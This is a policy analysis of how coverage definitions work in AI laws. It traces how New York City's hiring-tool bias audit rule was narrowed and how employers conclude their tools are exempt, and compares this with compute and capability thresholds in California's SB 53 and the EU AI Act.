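# Narrow Definitions in AI Law: New York City's Hiring Law and the Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Reporting

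## Coverage definitions and how to compare them

Laws that require companies to report on their artificial intelligence (AI) systems must specify which companies and systems they cover. In New York City, an employer that screens job applicants with software must publish a bias audit only if it gives the software's output enough weight in the decision. In California, a company that builds AI models must report on their dangers only if it used enough computation to train one. The two laws otherwise have little in common, but under both, the answer to one factual question can exempt a company from every duty, and the company is the first to answer it.

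New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers and employment agencies that screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT). An AEDT is software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to produce a score, ranking or recommendation that serves to "substantially assist or replace" the employer's discretion. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. In the city's worked example, the tool selects 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, which gives an "impact ratio" of 0.84. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The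 city keeps no central register of audits, and a poor ratio alone does not oblige the employer to do anything. *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study of the law's first months, describes the hope that job seekers will use this information to make better choices and that employers will therefore want fairer tools.

Frontier AI laws deal with the most capable general-purpose models and with much larger harms. California's SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), addresses "catastrophic risk", the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and summarise their risk assessments in a public report when they release a new model. They must also send the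 state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report serious safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The legislature's stated reason was that developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent and insufficient. In the European Union, developers of comparable models must notify the European Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, as Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains. New York State legislators brought their own frontier law, the RAISE Act, into line with California's definition in March 2026.

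### Four terms

A *coverage definition* is the part of a law that specifies which systems, companies or uses its duties apply to. SB 53's definition is largely a numerical threshold, which a developer meets once it trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that officials cannot enforce a rule, and companies cannot comply with it, without a workable way to tell whether a product is in the regulated category.

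*Self-classification* means that a company decides, at least at first, whether a rule covers it or its system. For example, an employer's lawyers read the city's rule, conclude that the recruiters' judgment counts for more than the software's score, and post no audit. Regulators commonly leave this decision to companies, and there is nothing improper in it.

In *reclassification*, a company changes how it describes or arranges a system, its use or its ownership so that the system falls outside the definition, while the risk stays about the same. For example, an employer might rewrite its procedure to give the system's score the same official weight as the interview, but keep hiring from the top of the ranked list. If recruiters actually start to depart from the list, the employer has changed its practice, and this is no longer reclassification.

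*Threshold drift* occurs when a fixed threshold no longer identifies the systems lawmakers had in mind because the technology has changed, even if no one is trying to avoid the law. For example, engineers might find that half the computation now produces a model as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; the number of operations a chip can perform per second would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of a few years ago, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week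 at full speed. Ten thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations.

For language models there is a standard shortcut. In training, a model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The training compute is then approximately

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens, repeats included. "Active" matters because many models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. The six comes from simple counting. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more while the algorithm works out how to correct it.

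Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Then C = 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25. This is just over the European threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of the Californian one.

The main reason for a safety law to measure training compute is scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as developers use more compute, with more data and larger models. Practical abilities also grow, but less predictably. *The role of compute thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model whose smaller versions could barely add or multiply, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Compute is also convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts.

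Compute is still a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions with several such layers can easily stop serving their purpose. Some dangerous models need very little compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites MegaSyn, a drug-design model that normally avoids toxic molecules. When researchers reversed this setting, the model proposed tens of thousands of potential poisons in less than six hours. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the compute for a model's initial training as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. Even Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, want them only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

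### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, regardless of what went into building it. For example, one description in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, referred to models that could make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Applying such a threshold requires testing the model, for example by having it find and exploit weaknesses in software. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which are defined by the likelihood and severity of harm. A model may be very good at breaking into computers and still pose little risk if nobody hostile can access it.

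A model's capabilities are closer than its training compute to what worries legislators, but they are harder to use as a threshold for coverage. They can be measured only once the model exists, which is too late for any duty about how to train it, and experts disagree about which tests to trust.

Laws also differ in how they use capability thresholds. SB 53 covers large developers based on compute and revenue, not capability, and each covered developer then defines its own capability thresholds in its published framework. In the EU, capability can decide coverage. Training above 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that a developer may rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model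 below the compute threshold.

### Four questions for any definition

A rule about the weight of a hiring score and a rule about 10^26 operations are hard to compare directly. They can be compared by asking which fact decides coverage, who knows that fact, who first decides whether a company is covered, and what a company must show if it says it is not covered.

| | Local Law 144 | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
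|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding fact | The weight an employer gives to the tool's output | Operations used in training; for the heavier duties, revenue as well | Capability, presumed high above a compute line |
| Who knows it | The employer | The developer and, in part, whoever runs the computers | The developer and, in part, whoever runs the computers or tests the model |
| Who decides first | The employer | The developer | The developer, though the Commission can designate a model itself |
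| What a company outside must show | Nothing in advance | Nothing in advance | Below the line, nothing in advance; above it, evidence of lesser capability |

New York City's definition does badly on the second question. Two employers can license identical software from the same vendor, and only one of them will owe an audit, because each decides how much the score counts. The vendor doesn't know how much weight an employer gives the score, and applicants generally don't know that or what software is used. Applicants can complain to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, but the City of New York's guidance asks them to give the name and type of the tool, which they may not know if the employer never disclosed it. The law also provides no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion that it is exempt.

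A missing audit therefore proves very little. The employer may have no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is exempt. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. The term describes what the public knows rather than what the employer has done. Outsiders cannot call the missing audit a violation because they cannot tell whether the law applies.

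Compute does better here, though perhaps by less than one might expect. A very large training run needs many chips, and the company that operates them can often estimate how much computation they performed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, says this kind of check is possible but may require monitoring the developer's computing resources. Outsiders may find it easier to repeat a capability test, if they have access to the model.

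The same report explicitly draws the comparison with New York, warning that a law may fail "due to widespread null compliance" if regulated companies alone determine whether they are in scope. This goes somewhat beyond the New York evidence. Null compliance is a gap in what outsiders know, so it can be widespread whether wrongful exemptions are many or few. The warning is still sound as advice on designing laws, and California's legislators seem to have heeded it. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must review SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, and must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple this is to determine and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. The department can only recommend changes, so until the legislature acts on them, coverage still depends first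 on the developer's own count.

### How a law's reach shrinks

A law can end up covering less than its sponsors intended because legislators or regulators narrow the text, companies reclassify their systems to fall outside it, or technology changes in ways its definitions don't cover.

The city's regulators narrowed Local Law 144 when they wrote the rules that explain "substantially assist or replace". Coverage can also depend heavily on whether a definition joins its criteria with "or" or "and". California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, was the forerunner of SB 53. SB 1047 at one stage covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators deleted the performance test and required a model to pass the compute line *and* cost more than $100 million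 to train. *Legal Considerations* observes that the cost condition excluded nothing in the short term, since so much computation cost more than that anyway. It would have excluded models later, as computation grew cheaper.

Coverage definitions differ in how much a company must give up to fall outside them. An employer who rewrites a hiring procedure to avoid New York City's law gives up almost nothing. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold is harder to evade, because a developer who trains with less compute will generally end up with a less capable, and so less risky, model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, are less confident. A developer can, for example, train a new model on the outputs of an existing one (distillation) and obtain much of the older model's ability while staying under the threshold.

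*The role of compute thresholds* reports estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. If that continued, the performance that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years. A threshold fixed at 10^26 may therefore miss an efficient and dangerous model. It may also cover dozens of models that are no longer anywhere near the frontier. Maldonado cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

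Reclassification and drift are not always easy to tell apart. Heim and Koessler regard gains in algorithmic efficiency as gradual progress in the field, not circumvention, while Pistillo and Villalobos see compute-saving techniques as potential loopholes. A developer who distils a model to make it cheaper to run may produce the same model as one who does so to avoid reporting. The remedies still differ, because regular updating can correct for drift but will not reveal a company that misdescribes what it does.

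Reports may also be missing because covered companies ignore the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York's State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Employers who don't expect anyone to check have little need to argue that they fall outside the definition.

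## How New York City's definition of a hiring tool was narrowed

New York's City Council adopted a fairly broad definition of a hiring tool in 2021. Ten months later, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) narrowed it sharply in its first draft rules. The department then made smaller changes, some narrowing the definition further and others broadening it. Most of the business requests on the public record came after that first draft, though some critics blame industry lobbying for the result.

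### From the bill to the law

Local Law 144 began as a Council bill, Int. 1894-2020. As introduced, the bill also covered decisions about the "terms, conditions, and privileges of employment", according to *Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2022), comments from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for civil rights in digital technology. That phrase would presumably have covered software that sets pay, assigns shifts or selects workers for discipline. The Council passed an amended version, Int. 1894-A, on November 10, 2021, according to *New York City Issues Proposed Rules on Law* (2022), a briefing from the employment law firm Seyfarth Shaw. In the enacted text, an "employment decision" means only screening candidates for jobs or employees for promotion, so most software for managing existing staff was no longer covered.

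The remaining definition was still broad. It covered "any computational process" that came from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI, as long as it met the "substantially assist or replace" test. The Council defined neither "data analytics" nor "substantially". It excluded tools such as junk email filters, calculators and spreadsheets, but only if they do not "automate, support, substantially assist or replace" decisions and do not materially affect people. DCWP therefore had to settle how the law treats a tool that merely supports a recruiter's decision, which doesn't qualify for the exclusion but doesn't clearly meet the definition either.

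### Three ways to meet the test

DCWP published its first draft of the rules on September 23, 2022, in its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*. The draft kept the Council's definition and specified what "substantially assist or replace" means. An employer's use of a tool could meet that test in any one of three ways.

Under the first test, the employer relies "solely" on the tool's output, "with no other factors considered". For example, a company that receives 2,000 applications and interviews the 100 people with the highest scores, without anyone reading the other 1,900 applications, is using only the score to decide whom to interview.

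The second part of the definition applies when the output is one of several criteria and the employer gives it more weight than "any other criterion in the set". The score can count for less than half of the decision, but a tie for the highest weight is not enough. The law therefore doesn't cover a tool whose score counts for 40% if the interview also counts for 40% and experience for 20%, but it does cover one whose score counts for 15% if seventeen other criteria count for 5% each. CDT used the same 40% and 15% figures to argue that the test would give inconsistent results. It also described how an employer could exploit the test by buying several tools and weighting them equally, so that none would qualify, by weighting one tool slightly above the rest and auditing only that one, or by giving the score exactly the same weight as an interview.

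The third limb covers employers that use the output to "overrule or modify" conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment. An employer overrules a recruiter's conclusion if she wants to advance a candidate but company policy rejects him for scoring below 60 points. It modifies her conclusion if she ranks a candidate fifth and a good score moves him up to third.

Read literally, "modify" could have covered almost any score that recruiters pay attention to, because such a score will change some of their conclusions. The second part of the definition would then hardly have been needed. Few people seem to have read the draft that way at the time. In an October letter included in DCWP's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the payroll and human-resources company ADP said it was pleased that the law would apply only where the tool was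 "the primary factor". CDT read the draft in much the same way but objected to it. Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, told clients in *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* (2022) that the new definitions "narrow some of the more broadly worded language in the Law".

The September draft also narrowed the law in other ways. It defined a candidate as someone who "has applied for a specific employment position", which left out software that searches résumé databases for people to approach or determines who sees a job advertisement. The draft also excluded the output of tools that only transcribe interviews or convert documents. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) objected that transcription software has known racial biases, and that employers may feed its output into another tool.

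DCWP also spelled out the technical half of the definition, the list running from machine learning to data analytics. A technique had to meet three conditions:

- It generates a prediction or a classification.
- A computer at least partly identifies the inputs, their relative importance and the model's other parameters, in order to improve accuracy.
- Developers refine the inputs and parameters "through cross-validation or by using training and testing data".

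In cross-validation, developers repeatedly set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest and check its predictions against the part they set aside.

### The second draft and the final rule

DCWP published a second draft on December 23, 2022, again titled *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*. It deleted the words "or modify", which DCWP said was to ensure that the definition "is focused". The deletion removed the clearest basis for applying the law to a tool that moves candidates up or down a recruiter's list without outweighing or overruling anything else.

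The deletion mattered for a very common use of these tools, in which software cuts a pile of résumés to a shortlist and a manager chooses from it. The software company TruEra argued in comments to DCWP that the old wording would have covered this case more clearly. CDT warned that employers could now call a tool's outputs "recommendations" and let staff rubber-stamp them. DCWP also narrowed the definition of "screen". In September it had meant deciding whether "someone" should advance, but now it referred only to a candidate or an employee up for promotion. This made the exclusion of targeted job advertising more explicit.

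The last round of changes, in April 2023, widened part of the definition. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) kept the three limbs from December but revised the technical half, with the stated purpose "to expand its scope". DCWP deleted the condition about cross-validation and testing data and loosened the second condition, so that a computer must set "other parameters" only "if applicable".

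HireVue, which sells video interviewing and assessment software, had pointed out the problem three months earlier, at DCWP's January 23 hearing. The company's chief psychologist explained that cross-validation is good practice but optional, so a vendor could skip it and escape the law (DCWP, 2023). This slightly overstated the problem, because the draft also accepted "training and testing data" and a vendor would have had to do without both. Still, it would have been strange to exempt models because their developers had tested them less.

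The wider technical half of the definition still covers only tools in which a computer plays some part in identifying the inputs and their importance. If a manager chooses the keywords and sets the points for each one by hand, a program that adds up the points probably falls outside the definition, even though it may reject the same people as a trained model would. DCWP kept this condition after the research institute Data & Society asked it to remove it, on the grounds that bias matters however the developer built the system.

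DCWP also added a sentence to its worked example of an employer that screens résumés, stating that the employer needs an audit even though it uses the tool "only to screen at an early point in the application process". This weakened a common criticism of the December draft. At the January hearing, Andrew Hamilton, a former president of the New York chapter of the National Black MBA Association, had argued that the draft required audits only where an employer had handed hiring over to computers completely. He overlooked the second limb, and the new sentence makes his reading harder to defend because it shows that the relevant decision can be an early screening decision. But the example assumes that the software is an AEDT, so it doesn't settle whether a résumé filter still counts if recruiters also look through the rejected résumés.

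### Did industry lobbying cause the narrowing?

AHEAD, a coalition of civil rights and community groups, made this accusation in a January 2023 letter to Mayor Eric Adams, which DCWP published with other comments. The letter said that business interests had encouraged regulators to draft "an extremely narrow definition" that would exempt almost all common hiring tools. Rafael Espinal, a former council member who then ran the Freelancers Union, thought the proposed scope would make the law "practically useless" and warned against rules that pandered to business. Neither AHEAD nor Espinal named a company that had asked for the three limbs or described a meeting where anyone had.

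All three parts of the definition were already in the draft of September 23, 2022, which was open for public comment until October 24. Comments on that draft therefore cannot have produced them, which is evidence against the simplest version of the accusation.

Outside groups may still have influenced the wording earlier. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, gave DCWP testimony about the law on June 6, 2022, so the agency was hearing outside views more than three months before it published anything. In November she complained that the conversation had so far been "dominated by the voices of commercial entities", chiefly vendors and employers. This makes early lobbying plausible but does not show that anyone lobbied for this wording. DCWP also had its own reasons to want a definite test, because it had to enforce a vague phrase.

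The evidence for business influence on the December draft is stronger. DCWP attributed the changes to "various issues raised in the comments", and it deleted "or modify" although CDT and the NYCLU had both asked for a broader definition. But it did not name the comments that persuaded it, and the business letters do not make clear who proposed the deletion. ADP had praised the September wording, which included "modify". Seyfarth's *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules to the Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) quoted the phrase but asked for other changes. BSA, a trade association for business software companies, may be the most likely source. BSA (2022) submitted comments on the first draft on October 24, and in January it welcomed the deletion, saying that it "appropriately focuses the definition". BSA could have welcomed the change whether or not it had asked for it.

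A smaller change in the same draft matches a commenter's request much more closely. Seyfarth, an employer-side firm, had asked DCWP to confirm that the law does not apply to tools for finding people who have not yet applied, and proposed replacing "individuals" and "applicants" in the audit provisions with "candidates for employment". DCWP made essentially that substitution in December. The new wording mainly removed doubt about an existing exclusion, since the September draft already defined candidates as applicants.

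Business groups also lost some important arguments. In January the US Chamber of Commerce asked DCWP to strike the second and third limbs, which would have left only tools that decide alone. It also wanted an exemption for automated résumé searches. DCWP agreed to neither. The Chamber, ADP, BSA and the Partnership for New York City, which represents large employers, wanted DCWP to let employers use their own staff as auditors, as the September draft had. DCWP had withdrawn that option in December, in line with CDT's request for stricter independence, and did not restore it. In its January comments, the Partnership discussed auditors, data and published results but did not ask for any change to the definition of a tool.

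Those who wanted a broader definition had little success in changing its three limbs. Selvena Brooks-Powers, the Council's majority whip and one of the 38 members who voted for the law, told the DCWP hearing that human judgment always plays some role in hiring. She feared that a strict reading would give employers a loophole. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, suggested restoring "or modify" and removing the words about greatest weight. Data & Society wanted audits of all algorithmic scoring systems, no matter how little weight an employer intended to give the score.

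These last two proposals were arguably too broad. Without the words about weight, the second limb would cover a score that counted for 1% of a decision, which is hard to call substantial assistance. CDT's more moderate alternative was to cover any tool whose output is "an important or significant factor in an employment decision". This would have been closer to the Council's language than the three limbs were, though employers would have complained, with some justification, that it was vague.

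| Request | Who made it | Did DCWP do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the second and third limbs | US Chamber of Commerce | No |
| Cover any "important or significant factor" | CDT | No |
| Restore "or modify" | Sanford Heisler Sharp, TruEra | No |
| Refer to "candidates for employment" in the audit provisions | Seyfarth | Yes, in December 2022 |
| Fix the cross-validation condition | HireVue | Yes, in April 2023 |
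| Let employers' own staff carry out audits | US Chamber of Commerce, ADP, BSA, Partnership for New York City | No |
| Allow more time before enforcement | Seyfarth, ADP | Yes, in two steps |

New York City first postponed the law from January to April 15, 2023. *Clarification Issued on NYC Law 144 Automated Employment Decision Tool* (Schmidt and Hendrick, 2022) attributes the delay to the high volume of comments. The final rule took effect on July 5, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

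This evidence doesn't prove that lobbying led to the three limbs, which did most of the narrowing, but lobbying is a reasonable explanation for the smaller changes of December 2022. Industry was also divided, because employers stood to gain from a narrower law while some hiring-technology and auditing companies stood to gain from a broader one. Pymetrics, a hiring-technology company, told the January hearing that the draft would exempt many if not most hiring technologies, and wanted old and new tools to face the same audits. BABL AI, which audits algorithms, called the test for substantial assistance "excessively high".

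### Why employers wanted a narrow definition

The main complaint was uncertainty. Seyfarth argued that employers could not tell which "computational processes" the law covered, and that covering every recruitment and onboarding tool would impose "crippling costs" and push companies back to manual work. Background checks, for example, may well use software to classify people, but the Council presumably did not mean to regulate them. The firm wanted DCWP to name the kinds of software it meant to cover.

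HireVue gave a more trivial example, a chatbot that asks applicants whether they are over 18 and uses machine learning only to recognise that "yep" means yes. The public would probably learn little from a bias audit of that chatbot. But the Council had already listed spreadsheets and email filters as exclusions, and other trivial software could be added to that list. A test based on how much weight a tool's output carries also exempts tools that are not trivial.

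Employers also doubted that anyone could do the audits properly. BSA told DCWP that AI auditing had no agreed standards and no professional body comparable to those for accountants, so companies could choose whichever auditor suited them. The Chamber and the Partnership made similar points. This was a serious objection in early 2023, but it bears more on how and when to require audits than on which tools need them, because the lack of standards makes an audit equally difficult whether a tool's score counts for 60% of a decision or 30%.

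Many employers did not record applicants' sex and race. Seyfarth explained that these employers could be stuck, because they could not audit a tool without the data, use the tool without an audit, or collect the data without using the tool. DCWP addressed this in the December draft by allowing auditors to use test data when real hiring records are insufficient, which did not require exempting any tools.

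NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, according to its submission in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022). It asked for a healthcare exemption, mainly because it feared the ten-day notice period would delay hiring nurses, but DCWP did not grant one.

The two sides largely agreed that human recruiters are biased, but drew opposite conclusions. The Chamber argued that AI helps employers avoid their own unconscious bias, so the rules should not discourage its use. Pymetrics' founder, Frida Polli, argued in a statement read at the DCWP hearing that having a human reviewer is no reason to waive an audit, since the reviewer may add bias as easily as remove it. Data & Society thought the reviewer might not change much anyway. It cited research on how people in organisations use algorithmic scores, and concluded that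 where their incentives favour trusting the computer, they follow it the vast majority of the time, even when told to use their own judgment. If so, the weight a score is officially given does not reliably show how much it influences decisions.

The three parts of the definition gave employers less certainty than they appear to. The AI governance company Credo AI told DCWP that very few organisations measure how much a tool's output contributes to a decision. An employer that has never assigned weights must decide which factor counts most, and an inspector would have trouble proving that decision wrong. BSA asked whether a company whose staff can override a score must produce records showing that its tool is out of scope. The draft did not mention such a requirement, so BSA inferred that there was none. DCWP did not add one to the final definition.

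## How employers conclude that their tools are exempt, and how many do

Suppose a company in Manhattan receives 1,000 applications for a job, and software gives each applicant a score out of 100. Under the company's written procedure, the score counts for 30% of the hiring decision, a recruiter's rating of the CV for 35% and an interview for 35%. The company's lawyer compares this procedure with the three limbs of DCWP's definition:

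- The company doesn't rely solely on the score, because the CV and the interview count as well.
- The score doesn't outweigh the other criteria, because each of them counts for more.
- The score doesn't overrule anyone's conclusion, because the software runs before a recruiter has reached one.

The lawyer concludes that Local Law 144 does not apply, and the company publishes no audit.

But the recruiters read only the 50 CVs with the highest scores out of 1,000. The weights of 30, 35 and 35 describe how the company chooses among those 50 people. The other 950 have no CV rating and no interview, so the company rejected them on the score alone. The law treats screening as an employment decision in its own right, so the cut from 1,000 to 50 should count as one that relied solely on the software.

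The cut can even defeat the company's own formula. Suppose the top 50 all scored at least 70. Applicant A scored 60, but would have earned 95 for her CV and 95 for her interview. Her total would have been

0.30 × 60 + 0.35 × 95 + 0.35 × 95 = 84.5

Applicant B scored 80 and then 75 on each of the other two, which gives him 76.5. Applicant A ranks higher under the formula, but the recruiters meet only B.

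The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) appears to read its rule this way. *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), its slides for firms that perform bias audits, gives résumé software that determines who gets an in-person interview as an example of a tool that is "the only factor" in a decision. K.C. Halm, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, made a similar argument in *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black's September 2023 article for the Cybersecurity Law Report. If a tool leaves only 30 résumés for people to review, he said, the employer has arguably relied solely on its output, "which brings you back in scope".

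The company could reply that its recruiters are free to look further down the list. Jey Kumarasamy of Luminos Law told Fleischer-Black that recruiters depart from the scores when the software returns too few strong candidates, or when their keywords bring up people with the wrong skills. He also said that in many cases nobody will read the lowest-ranked applications. If a recruiter opens all 1,000 files and takes the score into account, the score is one factor among several and may not carry the most weight. An outsider could not distinguish this from 950 automatic rejections, and the company might later have trouble doing so too if it keeps no record of which files its recruiters opened.

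It is also unclear whether the law covers filters. Many employers use "knockout questions" to remove applicants who, for example, lack a required certificate or can't lift a certain weight. James Sherer of BakerHostetler thought that an employer might need an audit if it combined enough of these questions in a sufficiently sophisticated algorithm, but that nobody knew where the threshold was.

### The reasons employers gave

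Fleischer-Black looked for audits on the websites of the city's 20 largest employers and of companies that auditors listed as clients. With tips from lawyers and auditors, he found audits for five companies: Bloomberg, Morgan Stanley, NBC Universal, The Hartford and Frito-Lay. Lawyers and auditors also described to him three arguments that other companies used to justify publishing nothing.

Employers' most common reason for considering their tools exempt seems to have been that people were sufficiently involved in the decisions. Paul White, who audits workforce practices at Resolution Economics, said that several of his clients set aside their audits after DCWP adopted its final rule in April 2023. They told him that they had enough "substantial human involvement" and their tools did not replace human decision-making. Sherer had heard much the same from organisations that thought their tool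 was "not sufficiently determinative".

The timing of White's story is a little odd, because the test about the heaviest criterion had been in DCWP's drafts since September 2022 and the April changes mostly widened the definition. Perhaps his clients had begun their audits to meet an earlier deadline and dropped them once they had a final text to rely on. Their reasoning, as White reported it, was incomplete, because the law covers tools that substantially assist a decision as well as tools that replace one. But White did not describe how the clients used their software, so they may have been right that it was exempt. Kumarasamy thought many companies were "reasonably" taking this position.

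A cruder version of the argument held that the law covered only tools used without any human oversight. SHRM, a professional association for human-resources staff, reported this in February 2024 and quoted the head of an AI governance company, who said that a tool is in scope if it entirely automates a decision. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* likewise described the law as applying to employers that depend solely on AI. Both summaries omit that the law also covers tools that count for more than any other factor and tools that overrule a recruiter. Employers who relied on such summaries could easily have mistaken a covered tool for an exempt one. *Null Compliance*, a study by Cornell University researchers, found notices on several employers' websites telling applicants that the company did not rely solely on automated tools, which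 is not enough to exempt an employer from the law.

The second argument Fleischer-Black heard was that an employer could exclude New York candidates from its automated screening. Kumarasamy had seen companies discuss this but did not know whether any had done it. Other lawyers saw drawbacks. Keith Ybanez of Husch Blackwell said the city is too big an economic centre for many companies to leave out. Sherer pointed out that removing a notably diverse group of candidates might worsen a tool's bias results elsewhere.

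An employer that stops using a tool for New York jobs complies with the law because it has nothing left to audit. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) told auditors that the audit requirement depends on where the position is located, while the applicant's home address matters only for the notices. A company that excluded applicants with New York addresses from the tool would therefore still need an audit to use it for a job in Manhattan. Whether a fully remote job requires an audit depends on where the employer has offices. If it has them both inside and outside the city, DCWP's slides give no rule beyond a "fact specific analysis", which the employer again performs first.

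The third argument was about the meaning of "publish". Sherer said some companies may have reasoned that they had to give the audit summary to candidates but not to the general public. This is a weak reading, because the rule requires employers to post the summary on the employment section of their website. A company that makes this argument also concedes that the law covers its tool, so it is not claiming to be exempt.

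Employers had a good reason to look for such arguments. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, regulators treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring practice may be discriminatory. An employer that complies with Local Law 144 can therefore give a plaintiff's lawyer or a federal agency evidence against itself. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for a single violation, and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. Amanda Blair, a lawyer at Fisher Phillips, told SHRM that disclosure invites scrutiny, which makes it tempting to wait until the city starts enforcing the law seriously.

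### What the Cornell study counted

*Null Compliance* is the most systematic attempt to find out how many employers publish audits. The researchers recruited 155 students from a lecture class, trained them for an hour and asked them to search as a job seeker would. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students searched employers' websites, LinkedIn profiles and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked everything the students recorded and removed false positives.

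The students covered 391 employers, chosen at random from a longer list. The list was mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, plus well-known internship providers and employers from the researchers' pilot study.

| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
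| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

The sample isn't typical of the city's employers. It leans towards professional jobs, and employers that hire warehouse or restaurant staff may use different software. The pilot study looked specifically for published audits, so including employers from it probably raised the total. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. They may also have missed some audits. When Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf, two replied with audit reports that the students had not found.

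The researchers list seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing. The right-hand column below applies the law's requirements to each of them.

| Possible reason | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no AEDT | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
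| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Yes |
| It has an audit and sends its notices by email or post | Not by sending them that way, but it must still post the audit summary online |
| It has posted the audit or the notice somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

All seven are plausible, and the study offers some evidence that employers keep audits private or post them where they are hard to find. Students who failed to find an audit had often clicked through more than 15 pages before they ran out of time. In a companion study, several audit firms told researchers that clients had paid for audits of systems the law covered and then declined to post them. One employer had taken down an audit that showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. The audit firms' accounts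 are better evidence of violations than the students' search, but none of them concerns an employer that claimed an exemption.

The study therefore provides a rate of visible compliance, 18 out of 391 or about 5%, but no violation rate. To calculate a violation rate, the researchers would need to know how many employers the law covered. Call that number C, and consider only the 267 employers with openings in the city. If the 14 that published audits were all covered, the share of covered employers that published nothing is

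(C − 14) / C

The share is zero if C is 14, half if C is 28, and 95% if all 267 employers used covered tools. We can't tell from the study which is closest, because C depends on how much weight each employer gives its software. Even the assumption about the 14 is doubtful, since a cautious employer may publish an audit the law doesn't require. One employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer explaining why it believed its tool was not an AEDT.

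Surveys of how many companies use hiring software don't show how many conclude that their tools are exempt. Fleischer-Black cites studies finding that about 75% of large companies use such software. But some products schedule interviews or summarise résumés rather than rank people, and *Null Compliance* suggests that these lower-stakes products are more common. Many employers that use AI in hiring could therefore be right that the law doesn't cover them.

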